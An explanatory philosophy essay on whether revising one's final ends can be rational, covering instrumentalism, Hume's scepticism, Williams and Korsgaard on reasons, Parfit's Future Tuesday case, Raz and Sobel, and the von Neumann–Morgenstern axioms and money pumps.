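# Whether revising one's fundamental goals is part of rationality

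## What it means to call rationality the achievement of goals

Practical rationality is what people attribute to actions, choices and plans when they call them sensible rather than foolish. On a widespread definition, an agent (anyone or anything that chooses between actions) is rational to the extent that it takes effective steps towards what it wants. This definition is useful because it lets an observer judge a choice without first settling what is worth wanting. But people also acquire goals, abandon them and replace them, sometimes including the goals that everything else in their lives had served. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a change can itself be rational, and the definition does not settle the question.

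*A question on rationality*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asks what chooses our preferences, values and goals if rationality is what achieves them. It imagines a man called Bob who gains the power to rewrite his own wants. Bob deletes his craving for alcohol, which is easy to defend because he had already been working hard to keep alcohol off his mind. He then keeps deleting whatever seems inefficient until his only remaining goal is his own survival, and he has no other goal by which to judge it.

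In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, which hardly anyone denies, is that rational choice involves seeking effective means to one's ends. The second is that rational choice involves nothing more, so ends are taken as given. According to Schmidtz, the social sciences built their model of rationality by inferring the second, stronger claim from the first.

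If rationality is the achievement of goals, "achievement" has to mean how well a choice suits the agent's goals given her evidence, so that bad luck does not count against her. *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip 2021) adapts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which someone orders a gin and tonic and the barman serves petrol that looks and smells like one. Drinking it would defeat the customer's goals, but she would not be irrational to drink it, because all her evidence suggests that it is gin.

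### Kinds of ends

Philosophers usually call a goal an "end", and Schmidtz uses the word descriptively, for whatever a person pursues, whether or not she ought to. Suppose someone wakes up wanting to run two miles. If she wants to run just to be out running, the run is a *final end*, something she pursues for its own sake (also called an "ultimate goal" or "terminal value"). If she wants to run only because she wants to be healthy, the run is an *instrumental end*, something she pursues only because it helps bring about a further end. If she wants to run because she wants some aerobic exercise, the run is what Schmidtz calls a *constitutive* end, since the run is itself the exercise rather than a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of playing one measure of a sonata, which partly constitutes playing the sonata. Philosophers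 often count such parts as means, in a broad sense. The categories overlap, since a person can run both for love of it and for her health.

A *goal hierarchy* arranges an agent's goals by what serves what, with the final ends at the top. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone pockets his car keys so that he can open the car, drive to the supermarket and get chocolate. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, he takes the keys out of his pocket again. People often revise instrumental ends in this way, because they find that those ends no longer serve the end above. A final end has no end above it, so this kind of criticism does not apply to it. Schmidtz concedes that whatever justifies a final end must be a different kind of story from the one that justifies the links leading up to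 it.

The philosopher John Kleinig notes that it is contestable whether all of a person's ends fall under a single one, such as living well. If they do, many apparent changes of final end are really changes in how someone pursues that single end. It is also hard to tell where a given goal sits in the hierarchy. Yudkowsky points out that English uses the word "want" both for an end, such as saving a sister's life, and for a means to it, such as giving her penicillin. He thinks people can often identify their final goals by asking what they would do in different circumstances, but that this method is error-prone.

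*Goal revision* means adding, dropping, replacing or re-ranking final ends. The man with the car keys does not revise his final ends when he calls a pizza service and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

### Preferences and expected utility

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, works with preferences. A preference ranks one outcome above another. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete (given any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C), and suppose they also meet some further conditions on gambles. Then it is possible to assign numbers to outcomes so that her choices always maximise the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The assignment is her *utility function*, and the weighted average for a given action is that action's *expected utility*:

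EU(action) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

P is the probability the agent assigns to an outcome, and U is the utility she assigns to it. In Yudkowsky's example, a woman has pneumonia, and her sibling can either give her penicillin or withhold it. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The sibling assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. Giving penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the sibling should give it.

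If we swap the two utilities, so that the sibling wants her dead, penicillin scores 0.1 and withholding it scores 0.7, and the same procedure leads to withholding it. No step in the calculation tests the utilities themselves.

The formula also helps distinguish a change of means from a change of final ends when someone changes her mind. In this simple model, the first is a change in P and the second is a change in U. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, P would change and the wish to administer it would disappear, but U would stay the same. The formula specifies how an agent should act given the utility function she already has.

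Because a utility function covers everything the agent cares about, this framework allows somewhat more criticism of her choices than one that considers only single ends and their means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the case of a person whose desire for leisure would frustrate the professional success that matters more to her. She can be wrong to indulge that desire, but the grounds for criticizing her are still her own other ends. Versions of the framework also differ on which preferences to count. The more common version counts only those the agent has when she chooses, while another also counts those she will have later in life, so a goal she has not yet acquired can weigh against one she has now.

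### Coherence and good reason

An agent can meet this standard and still want something appalling. The encyclopedia's article on instrumental rationality gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that he will do so if, and only if, he intends to press a certain button. Intending to press it makes his attitudes coherent, but whether he ought to press it depends on where reasons come from. He ought to if they come from an agent's desires, but presumably not if they come from what is valuable independently of anyone's desires.

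Philosophers call coherence among a person's attitudes *structural rationality* and responsiveness to good reasons *substantive rationality*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), an observer can spot incoherence without knowing anything about the person's circumstances or deciding which of her attitudes is mistaken. To judge whether she has good reason for an attitude, the observer needs to know what information she has and the reasons for and against the attitude.

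Fogal and Worsnip argue that both kinds are real, using cases where one person goes wrong in both ways at once. Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, although counting gives her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and takes up time she could spend on something better. She knows that she must keep track of the number so far, but she can't be bothered to. Keeping a tally would make her coherent, but her project would still be pointless. If she gave up counting, she would correct both faults. As far as coherence goes, neither change is better than the other. On one widely discussed reading, the principle that one should take the means to one's ends requires only that Talia either take the means or drop the end.

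Not all philosophers accept this division. Some try to reduce coherence to responding correctly to reasons. Others reserve the word "rational" for coherence, so they can agree that Talia has no good reason to count grass but deny that this makes her irrational. It is debatable how much of this second disagreement is merely verbal, but it makes the claim "final ends cannot be irrational" ambiguous. Incoherence is typically a fault in a combination of attitudes, so a single final end is almost never incoherent by itself. Most of the dispute about final ends is over the harder question of whether there is good reason to have them.

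### The violin student

A seventeen-year-old violin student wants to win competitions. She also likes the prize money and her parents' approval, but she would want to win even without them, so winning is a final end for her. Over the next three years she changes course three times.

She first switches to a teacher whose pupils reach more finals. She still wants the same thing but has a new belief about how to get it, so only the probabilities in the formula have changed.

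A year later she decides that the kind of winning she really cares about is playing well rather than beating other people. Philosophers call this *specification*, or making a vague end more definite.

At twenty she stops entering competitions and takes up composing. She does not compose in order to win anything or to become a better violinist, and she would carry on if she learned that it did nothing for her playing. One final end has gone and another has taken its place, which is plainly goal revision. (A believer in a single supreme end might reply that she has found another way of living well. But then winning was never a final end in the first place.)

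Her decision about what winning consists in is much harder to classify. Specifying a vague end often seems harmless. The encyclopedia's article on practical reason points out that someone can want a successful career, or want to be a loyal friend, before she has worked out what either end demands of her. Until she decides, she has nothing definite from which to reason about means. If "winning" was vague in that way, the student has merely worked out what she was after. Suppose, though, that she plays badly in one competition and takes first prize, and plays superbly in another and comes second. If at seventeen she would have preferred the prize and now prefers the better performance, her preference has reversed and her utility function has changed. It seems fair to say that she has swapped one goal for another and kept the old word for it. If at seventeen she had never thought of the two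 as separable and had no preference between them, she has only filled a gap. A reversal seems likelier for an end like winning, which ordinarily involves beating somebody, while filling a gap seems likelier for an end like "a good career".

Both sides of the larger dispute can account for this episode. *Practical Rationality and the Limits of Instrumentalism* defends the view that only means are open to rational assessment, and treats certain arguments about the rationality of final ends as arguments about what is a constituent of what. On that approach, the student has reasoned about a constitutive end, which is a kind of means, and her final end has not changed. Henry Richardson (1994), by contrast, holds that people can determine their ends rationally, and proposes in *Rational Deliberation of Ends* that a person should specify an end in whatever way makes it fit best with all her other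 ends. On his view, the student has reasoned about her final end itself, and may have done so well or badly.

### Three questions and three views

The student's turn to composing raises three questions that are easy to run together:

- Can a final end be rational or irrational?
- Can an agent change a final end by reasoning?
- Is the process that changes final ends the same as the process that pursues them?

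Answering yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others. Emotions, which the encyclopedia discusses alongside beliefs and intentions, are an example. Fear of something one knows to be harmless is irrational, yet people do not typically form or alter their emotions by deliberating. The student's strong desire to win might likewise be unreasonable even if she could not change it by reasoning with herself.

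Reasoning could also change final ends even if no final end is rational or irrational in itself. Schmidtz describes Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career but doesn't know which. She concludes that becoming a surgeon would give her one, goes to medical school, and pursues surgery for its own sake. Her reasons for choosing the end differ from her reasons for pursuing it. Schmidtz takes this to show that a person can rationally choose a final end, and can do so with ordinary means-end reasoning. But the story doesn't show whether surgery is itself a rational end. Someone who thinks that ends can't be rational or irrational could accept the whole story and say that only Kate's choosing was rational, since it served a goal she already had.

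Or people might revise their final ends through a different kind of reasoning from the one they use to pursue them. The philosopher Elijah Millgram defends several such kinds in *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, including paying attention to pleasure as a way to find out what is desirable for its own sake. Suppose the student notices that composing absorbs her as no competition ever did, and takes this as evidence about what is worth wanting. She is reasoning, but not from a higher end that composing would serve. Her ends might equally have changed with little or no reasoning, after an injury or because she fell in with a crowd of composers.

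Three views recur in the debate. *Instrumentalism* is the view that practical rationality consists only in taking suitable means to the ends one has. It is most famously associated with David Hume and Bertrand Russell. *Rationalism about ends* is the view that final ends can meet or fail standards of reason. The *separate-process view* is the view that final ends change through a process distinct from the reasoning used to pursue them.

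Writers do not always mean the same thing by instrumentalism. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the doctrine that the choice of means can be more or less rational but ends cannot, which is a claim about standards of rationality. Andrei Buckareff, reviewing a book by Millgram, describes instrumentalists as holding that practical reasoning proceeds from desires "immune to revision", which is a claim about what reasoning can do. An argument for one claim does not necessarily support the other. The encyclopedia's article on instrumental rationality makes a similar point about the slogan that all deliberation is about means. Someone who accepts the slogan and grounds all reasons in desire can still criticise a person for intending an end that is not what she most wants.

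Instrumentalism and rationalism about ends contradict each other, but the separate-process view is compatible with either. An instrumentalist who admits that final ends change must explain how, and can say that a process outside reasoning changes them. A rationalist can accept that such a process produces our ends and still hold that some of them are unreasonable. An instrumentalist can ask whether the student's turn to composing frustrates something she wants more, and whether she is now going about composing sensibly. A rationalist will also ask whether she had good reason to stop caring about winning.

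## The argument that reason cannot judge ultimate goals

If we ask whether the violin student had good reason to stop caring about winning, we assume that reason can judge such a change. David Hume denied this. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he described reason as the discovery of truth and falsehood. Beliefs can be true or false because they represent the world, but desires don't represent anything, so they can't be true or false. Hume concluded that desires can't conflict with reason. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight unease.

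Hume did allow that people can loosely call a desire unreasonable in two cases. Someone may fear or hope for a thing that doesn't exist, or she may choose inadequate means because she is wrong about causes and effects. If the student gave up competitions because she falsely believed that an injury had ruined her hand, Hume could criticize her, though strictly speaking he would be criticizing her belief.

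Bertrand Russell defined reason in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954) as choosing the right means to an end one wishes to achieve, and wrote that it has nothing to do with the choice of ends. The economist Herbert Simon took the same view in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), where he compared reason to a gun for hire. He held that reasoning only turns inputs into outputs, so it cannot produce a goal unless the inputs include one.

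Russell and Simon assume that reason at least governs means, but Hume may not have accepted even that. On his account intentions and actions, like desires, can't be true or false, so failing to take the means to one's ends can't be contrary to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on instrumental rationality describes a driver who wants to reach Memphis and wrongly believes that highway 95N leads there. For Hume, the driver's belief is unreasonable, but his intention to stay on the road is not. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard, conclude that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason altogether, though Kieran Setiya has objected to this reading. *Hume and instrumental reason* (1998) argues that a modern instrumentalist can't escape the problem just by rejecting Hume's narrow idea of reason, because someone could rebuild his sceptical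 arguments from her own core assumptions.

A case from John Broome shows why few people want to follow Hume here. A hotel is on fire, and a guest who intends to live knows that he can escape only through the open window. Instead, he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He has no false beliefs, yet he is surely irrational. An instrumentalist who agrees has to treat failing to take the means to one's end as a fault in its own right. She then cannot use Hume's argument to protect ends, because if ends were beyond criticism for being neither true nor false, the guest's inaction would be too. She needs a different argument to exempt final ends from criticism while still calling the guest irrational.

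### The regress argument

Instrumentalism has an obvious appeal. As Millgram, who rejects it, puts the thought in *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, what could anyone offer in support of a practical conclusion except that it serves some goal or desire she already has? Hume pressed the point in a later book, *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Ask a man why he exercises, and he says that he wants to stay healthy. Ask why he wants that, and he says that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he has nothing more to offer, and Hume thought that the questions have to stop somewhere because they can't go on for ever. The argument runs as follows:

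1. To justify an end is to show that it serves some further end.
2. A chain of ends can't go on for ever or loop back on itself.
3. So every chain stops at an end that serves no further end.
4. So nothing justifies the end at which it stops.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that only a further end can justify an end. This claim fairly describes how people justify instrumental ends, but the argument applies it to every end without explanation. Someone who thinks that pain is bad in itself will reply that what pain is like gives the man a reason to hate it, and that this reason is not a further end. Schmidtz's example of Kate also challenges the claim. She settled on surgery in order to have a career, so she had a reason for adopting an end that she then pursued for its own sake.

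A similar regress threatens beliefs. People justify one belief by citing another, and eventually they have no more to cite. Few philosophers conclude from this that all basic beliefs are equally reasonable, so an instrumentalist has to explain why final ends are less open to rational criticism than basic beliefs. Hume's explanation was that beliefs, unlike desires, can be true or false, but the same argument implies that the man on the windowsill is not irrational.

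If nothing can justify a final end, then a lack of justification does not count against any particular one, and a man's preference for the destruction of the world is no less justified than another's hatred of pain. Instrumentalists want to say this about ends, but it is less clear that they can also hold that people have good reason to take the means to their ends.

### The motivational argument

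Bernard Williams offered a different route in his essay *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). His concern was what has to be true of a person before we can say that she has a reason to do something. With the steps written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. If someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for her to act for that reason.
2. She can act for it only if it connects with something that motivates her.
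3. Reasoning can give her a new motivation only by starting from motivations she already has.
4. So she has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning from her present motivations could lead her to be moved to do it.

Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. On Williams's view, Owen has no reason to join if nothing he cares about would lead him towards the army, even after clear and well-informed thought. His family might still call him ungrateful or heartless, but they would be wrong to say that he is overlooking a reason.

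Unlike the regress argument, this explains why a reason should matter to the person who is supposed to have it. It also supports a weaker conclusion than Russell's, because Williams understood both motivation and reasoning broadly. He counted a person's loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and habits of evaluation among her motivations. Her reasoning could include vividly imagining an outcome and losing all desire for it, or working out what would make for an entertaining evening when she began with only a wish to be entertained. So Williams could accept that the violin student reasoned her way out of wanting to win. He would insist only that her reasoning started from something she already cared about.

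In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Korsgaard replies by challenging the premise that reasoning needs an existing motivation to work on. She accepts that reasons must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as those people are rational, since grief, rage or exhaustion can stop anyone from being moved by a reason they have. The dispute is over whether a rational person could come to care about something just by recognising a reason for it. If so, Owen may have a reason that doesn't move him, and his indifference would be a failure on his part. Williams needs independent grounds for ruling this out, because the requirement that reasons be able to motivate doesn't rule it out.

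### Which goals an instrumentalist can still criticise

Neither argument rules out all criticism of goals. A man may want revenge on a neighbour for its own sake, then lose the desire when he learns that the neighbour never wronged him. Any instrumentalist can say that the man's goal was based on a false belief.

She can also object to a goal that conflicts with something the person wants more, such as a desire for leisure that would keep someone from professional success. This objection relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a *desire-based theory*, which holds that people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present intrinsic desires (the things they want for their own sake), taken as a whole. The theory is stricter than Hume's view, which is that knowingly preferring one's own lesser good to one's greater good is not contrary to reason.

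Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, notes that many philosophers who ground reasons in a person's own concerns ask what she would care about if she knew far more than she does. On such a theory, she can also be quite wrong about what she has reason to pursue because she lacks information, even if she has thought about it carefully.

It also seems incoherent to intend two things that one believes can't both happen, or to refuse to intend what one believes one ought to do. The encyclopedia raises both cases against the claim that failing to take the means to one's ends is the only kind of practical incoherence. An instrumentalist can probably explain the first, because a person with incompatible plans is bound to frustrate one of them. The second is harder to explain, because a person may think she ought to care about something she doesn't yet care about.

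### Future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man to whom almost none of these criticisms apply. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is completely indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. If he must choose between agony on a future Tuesday and mild pain on any other day, he chooses the agony. When the Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no strange beliefs. He knows that the pain will be just as bad on a Tuesday, that he will be the one to suffer it, and that the names of the days are a convention.

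Parfit thinks that this pattern of concern is clearly irrational, and many readers agree. If they are right, the regress argument starts from a false premise. The man's indifference is at fault because a pain's falling on a Tuesday has no bearing on how bad it is, not because the indifference frustrates some further end of his. The case also counts against Williams's conclusion, at least if the man could reason perfectly well from his present motivations and never come to care about pain on Tuesdays.

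An instrumentalist cannot fault the man by appealing to the desires he will have on Tuesday, when he will badly want the pain to stop, because he doesn't care now about what he will want then. Some versions of decision theory do count later preferences as well as present ones. They therefore require people to give weight to their future desires whether or not they care about them. That requirement may well be correct, but it is not a rule about taking the means to one's present ends.

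Sharon Street defends the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that a person's reasons depend on what they already value and what follows from it, and she thinks critics have described the case too thinly to support their verdict. If the man were otherwise like us, many of his other attitudes would conflict with his indifference, and he would be making a mistake by his own standards. If we imagine away those attitudes until everything he cares about is consistent, he is closer to an alien than to a confused human being. Street argues that it then no longer seems obvious that he is overlooking a reason.

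Street is probably right that our reaction to the case depends heavily on picturing an ordinary person with one odd gap, which makes the reaction weaker evidence than it first appears. But her defence also applies to other characters. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer and has no values that conflict with this, would have no reason to stop, and the instrumentalist has to accept this too. Anyone who finds that incredible will take it as a refutation, while Street takes it as a fact about how contingent our values are. More cases of this kind seem unlikely to settle the disagreement.

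### Whether the rule about means can stand alone

A different objection is that, even if the instrumentalist is right about ends, she still has to explain what entitles her to criticise anyone's choice of means. It has two forms.

The form of the objection associated with Hampton concerns the rule that everyone ought to take the means to their ends. Finlay's *Against All Reason?* sets out this objection before attacking it. The argument is that the rule is supposed to bind people whatever they desire, so its authority can't come from any particular desire. If instrumentalists accept this rule, they already accept one requirement of reason that doesn't depend on desire, and so have no principled ground for dismissing others, including moral ones.

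It doesn't help to say that people also happen to want to be instrumentally rational. The encyclopedia explains why with a variation on a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. Suppose somebody has an end, knows what it requires, and refuses to apply means-end reasoning to it. If we persuade her to adopt the further end of doing what instrumental rationality requires, she will refuse to apply means-end reasoning to that one too. James Dreier concludes, in the instrumentalist's favour, that instrumental reasons are the only ultimate kind, since nobody can be receptive to reasons at all without a disposition to take the means to their ends. The encyclopedia objects, rightly it seems, that this doesn't follow, because there could be other ultimate reasons even if a person needs that disposition to act on them.

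The other form of the objection concerns where reasons come from. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that the rule about means cannot stand alone, because there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends. One can think of means as inheriting their reasons from ends, so that if there is no reason for the final end, there is none to inherit. Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), also argued that instrumental rationality can't be all there is to rationality, and proposed coherence constraints on preferences.

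Both forms target a claim that instrumentalists hope to keep after the regress argument, that people have reason to take the means to ends that nothing justifies. Neither attacks a numbered step of the argument itself. *Practical Nihilism* describes how Korsgaard traps the instrumentalist between two opponents, one who believes there are no practical reasons at all and one who believes in reasons that bind everybody, whatever they want. Any argument that takes us from the first opponent's position to instrumentalism will also take us to the second's. And the first opponent can raise any doubt about instrumental reasons that the instrumentalist raises about universal ones.

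Korsgaard herself argues that to will an end, rather than merely want it, is to commit oneself to bringing it about. Someone who wills an end but ignores the means therefore fails to keep her own commitment. This explains the man on the windowsill well, but it is less able to explain people who pursue an end while seeing nothing good in it. They can still get the means wrong, yet it is doubtful that they have committed themselves to anything. Korsgaard adds that a person who always let timidity or idleness stop her would never really will anything, and so would not be an agent. Critics have pointed out that this gives nobody a reason to take the means on any single occasion, since one lapse won't destroy anyone's agency.

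### Two ways to answer: give up the rule, or give up its foundation

Finlay accepts the objection and gives up the rule. He holds that a genuine command of reason must be possible to violate and reasonable to expect of people. He then tests versions of the rule, revising each as it fails. The rule can't require people to take means they have never heard of, or to take every available means at once. It must also leave them free to drop the end. Otherwise, a man who has decided to give his wife a sapphire ring, and finds that he could get one only by theft, would be required to steal it.

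The hardest question is what counts as having an end under the rule. If wanting something is enough, the rule is too demanding. Finlay imagines valuing world peace for its own sake while believing that the only way to reach it is to slaughter half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to demand that he either start killing or stop valuing peace. So having an end must involve more than desire, such as pursuing the end. But the closer having an end comes to pursuing it, the harder it is to see how anyone could have an end without taking the means to it. Finlay concludes in *Against All Reason?* that no version of the rule is both reasonable and possible to violate, though some versions meet one condition or the other.

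This makes Hume's position consistent again, but Finlay must then explain why the singing hotel guest seems irrational. He thinks he can do so without appealing to any command of reason. There is also some doubt about the dilemma. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, grants that with a very simple end, such as taking a sip from the glass on one's desk, not reaching for the glass comes close to showing that one doesn't have the end. But most ends are more complicated and show in a person's feelings, plans and regrets over a long time, so someone can have an end and still neglect it, while feeling bad about doing so.

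Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, keeps the instrumental rule but rejects the demand for a deeper justification of it. He first addresses the complaint that instrumentalism never requires anything of anyone. The complaint would be right if a person's preferences were nothing more than her choices, since whatever she did would then be what she most preferred. Hubin compares this kind of instrumentalism to the king in *The Little Prince*, who claims that even the sun obeys him but consults an almanac before commanding a sunset. He also describes a man called Arnold, who pays a dollar each to use a Jacuzzi, a sauna, a pool, and then the Jacuzzi again. Judged by behaviour alone, Arnold is no different from someone with circular preferences who pays to end up where he started. Hubin answers that we should drop this behaviourist definition of preference,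 which has little to recommend it and which instrumentalism never needed.

He then turns to the complaint that instrumentalists can explain how reasons pass from ends to means but not how reasons arise. He thinks this misunderstands the theory. A Humean (in the modern sense, since Hubin doubts that Hume was one) holds that reasons begin with a person's desires and values, and so doesn't also have to show that there is some reason to have them. Hubin therefore denies that an end can supply a reason for the means only if there is already a reason for the end.

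This looks like a good reply to Korsgaard's point about passing reasons down a chain. Every theory of reasons has to start somewhere, and a Kantian has no obvious grounds for objecting that the Humean starts with desire. The reply does less to answer Hampton. The claim that desires give people reasons is itself supposed to hold whatever anyone desires, so Hubin's instrumentalist still believes in one basic normative truth that no desire explains. She can say that it is the only one, but then she needs an argument for accepting no others. She can no longer argue that desire-independent norms are mysterious, because she already accepts one.

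### Raz and Sobel on whether there is a separate rationality of means

Raz argues against the assumption, shared by most people in this dispute, that reasoning well about means is a distinct skill with its own standards.

People have reason to do whatever would help to bring about something worthwhile, whether or not it is a goal of theirs. Annabel, for example, has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She plainly has a reason to feed the child, so she also has a reason to buy food.

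Raz also holds that having a goal doesn't in itself give anyone a reason to pursue it. A would-be murderer can't create a reason to buy poison just by deciding to kill somebody. The same holds for good goals. A sick woman takes her medicine because the illness threatens her health, not because curing it is her goal. In his reply to critics, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, Raz compares an intention to a tree that leans northward. The tree's lean gives him no reason to go north, and he doesn't see why his intention to go there should, even though the intention is far more likely to make him go.

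Raz must then explain what is wrong with a person who has resolved to buy a car, knows that this requires making an offer, and never intends to make one. He says that her rational capacities are malfunctioning, and that the same malfunctions affect the choice of ends. A teacher who believes he ought to care about teaching well, and doesn't, may be weak-willed. So may a teacher who does care but can't bring himself to comment on his students' essays. Chronic dithering can stop a person from taking the means to an end or from adopting an end that she is in a position to know she should adopt. Raz concludes that no special standards govern means.

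If he is right, this counts against both arguments for instrumentalism. Annabel's reason comes from her child's needs, not from anything she wants, which contradicts the claim that only a further end can justify an end. It also contradicts Williams's conclusion, unless sound reasoning would lead her to care. And if the same standards apply to ends and means, an instrumentalist can't accept them for means and reject them for ends.

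Sobel objects that a ditherer who fails to adopt an end may also have the end of not wasting time, in which case she is failing to take the means to an end she already has. And even if Raz's examples work, they may show only that philosophers have defined instrumental rationality too narrowly. Sobel suggests a "broad" instrumental rationality that also covers acting on one's own verdicts about which ends to adopt. It would still be a distinct kind of rationality, because carrying out one's judgements is different from getting them right. He compares this to the difference in logic between a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, and a sound one, whose premises are also true. Experts agree much more about validity than about soundness, and people likewise agree much more about what someone should do given her aims than about which aims are worth having. That is a good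 reason to find instrumental rationality less puzzling than the rest of practical reason, and it doesn't depend on doubting that values have a place in a scientific picture of the world, which Raz suspects is one of the motives for this view.

Raz answers that this point is merely verbal, because if one set of standards governs all practical thought, calling them all "instrumental" makes no substantive difference. Also, a person can give herself a verdict only if she knows her own mind, which an indecisive person does not.

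Sobel is right that someone can make a practical mistake in pursuing a goal she never thought worthwhile. He imagines someone who thinks it crazy to go to a party, decides to go anyway, and then forgets to bring beer. It is hard to describe her mistake as a poor response to what she took to be valuable. But his broader notion gives up something that Russell's definition was meant to secure. If people can be irrational for failing to care about what they themselves judge worth caring about, then they can go wrong about a final end in at least one way that has nothing to do with means. An instrumentalist can accept Sobel's proposal, since it does not assess whether the judgement was correct, but only by admitting that people make judgements about final ends and that these judgements have some authority over them.

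The claim that goals provide no reasons remains contested. Schroeder, in *Instrumental Mythology*, complains that Raz assumes it with very little argument. Raz concedes that his case is indirect and that people may see the matter differently. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections to instrumental rationality are special cases of a wider doubt, developed by Niko Kolodny, about whether anyone has reason to be coherent at all. This makes the objections somewhat less damaging to instrumentalists, because a rationalist who appeals to coherence faces the same doubt.

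### Who has to make the case

When arguments on both sides are this inconclusive, much depends on which view one starts from, and people often start from instrumentalism. Nozick called instrumental rationality the default theory because everyone who discusses rationality can take it for granted, although he thought rationality involved more than taking the means to one's ends. On this view, the rationalist accepts everything the instrumentalist accepts and adds requirements about ends, so she has the burden of justifying them.

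In *Instrumentalism about Practical Reason: Not by Default* (2016), Thomas Schmidt takes instrumentalism to be the view that every requirement of practical reason derives from the principle that one ought to take suitable means to one's ends. Instrumentalism seems to be the modest option because rationalists add further requirements to this principle. Schmidt argues that this apparent modesty does not entitle it to default status.

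There are at least two reasons to agree with him. First, the word "every" commits the instrumentalist to denying many possible requirements, and she needs grounds for doing so. Second, the two sides agree on less than they seem to. An instrumentalist thinks that a poisoner who intends to kill has a reason to buy poison. Raz thinks the poisoner has no reason to buy it, though failing to do so might show that his mind isn't working properly. Both think that a poisoner who forgets the poison has made a mistake, but they disagree about what he has reason to do, so Raz is not simply accepting the instrumentalist's principle and adding to it.

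Once instrumentalism loses its default status, its defenders can't establish their view just by finding fault with what rationalists say about ends. They have to show that only a further end can justify an end, or that reasoning can produce a new motivation only from an old one. Rationalists have never granted either premise. Instrumentalism could still be true, and its loss of default status doesn't give rationalists an argument for their own view.

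## What consistency requires, and when a change of goal is a change of belief

Even if nothing can justify a final end, a person's ends can conflict. If rationality includes consistency, she will sometimes have to give up or re-rank something she wants for its own sake. So an instrumentalist may have to accept that rationality requires some revision of goals. How much it requires depends on how strict a standard of consistency the instrumentalist adopts.

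### The four axioms

The best-known standard comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 based expected utility on an agent's preferences over lotteries, as HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains. Abram Demski lists their four axioms, which in words are roughly these:

- **Completeness and transitivity:** the agent can rank all gambles from best to worst, with ties allowed.
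- **Continuity:** if she ranks B between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B in her eyes.
- **Independence:** if she likes A at least as much as B, then putting A in B's place inside a larger gamble never makes that gamble worse for her.

An agent who satisfies all four axioms has a utility function, and continuity shows where its numbers come from. Suppose the violin student ranks first prize above second prize and second prize above nothing. If first prize has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, and she is indifferent between a certain second prize and a 70 per cent chance of first prize (with nothing otherwise), then second prize has a utility of 0.7. This number measures how she already feels about coming second. The axioms don't determine whether she ought to feel that way, and someone who cares only about making paperclips can satisfy all four.

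*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person in an abusive relationship whose partner manipulates her into doing things that hurt or degrade her. We may think she shouldn't do them, but the fault arguably lies in her desires. She may still be maximising expected utility, because utility measures what she wants, not how well her life goes.

The axioms apply to preferences at a single time, so an agent whose final ends change doesn't violate them as long as her preferences satisfy them both before and after the change. Forbidding the change itself would take a further principle about how preferences should develop over time.

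### A money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent who violates it can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $1 to swap what she has for something she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay $1 to swap it for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. She then has A again but is $3 poorer, and a trader could repeat the same swaps.

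Reversing any one of the three preferences stops this:

- If she comes to prefer A to B, her ranking is A, C, B.
- If she comes to prefer B to C, her ranking is B, A, C.
- If she comes to prefer C to A, her ranking is C, B, A.

Each repair puts a different option at the top. If A, B and C are lives of winning competitions, composing and teaching, and she values each for its own sake, then any repair re-ranks her final ends, which is goal revision. An instrumentalist who accepts transitivity must therefore agree that rationality sometimes requires goal revision. But consistency gives her no basis for deciding which of the three lives to put first.

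It is less clear that the loss proves her irrational. An agent who saw the whole sequence coming could refuse the first trade. People also have good reasons for some trades that leave them where they started, with less money. Someone may sell a winter coat when forecasters predict a mild season, then buy another when the forecast changes. A person whose final ends change twice may lose money in the same way without ever having circular preferences.

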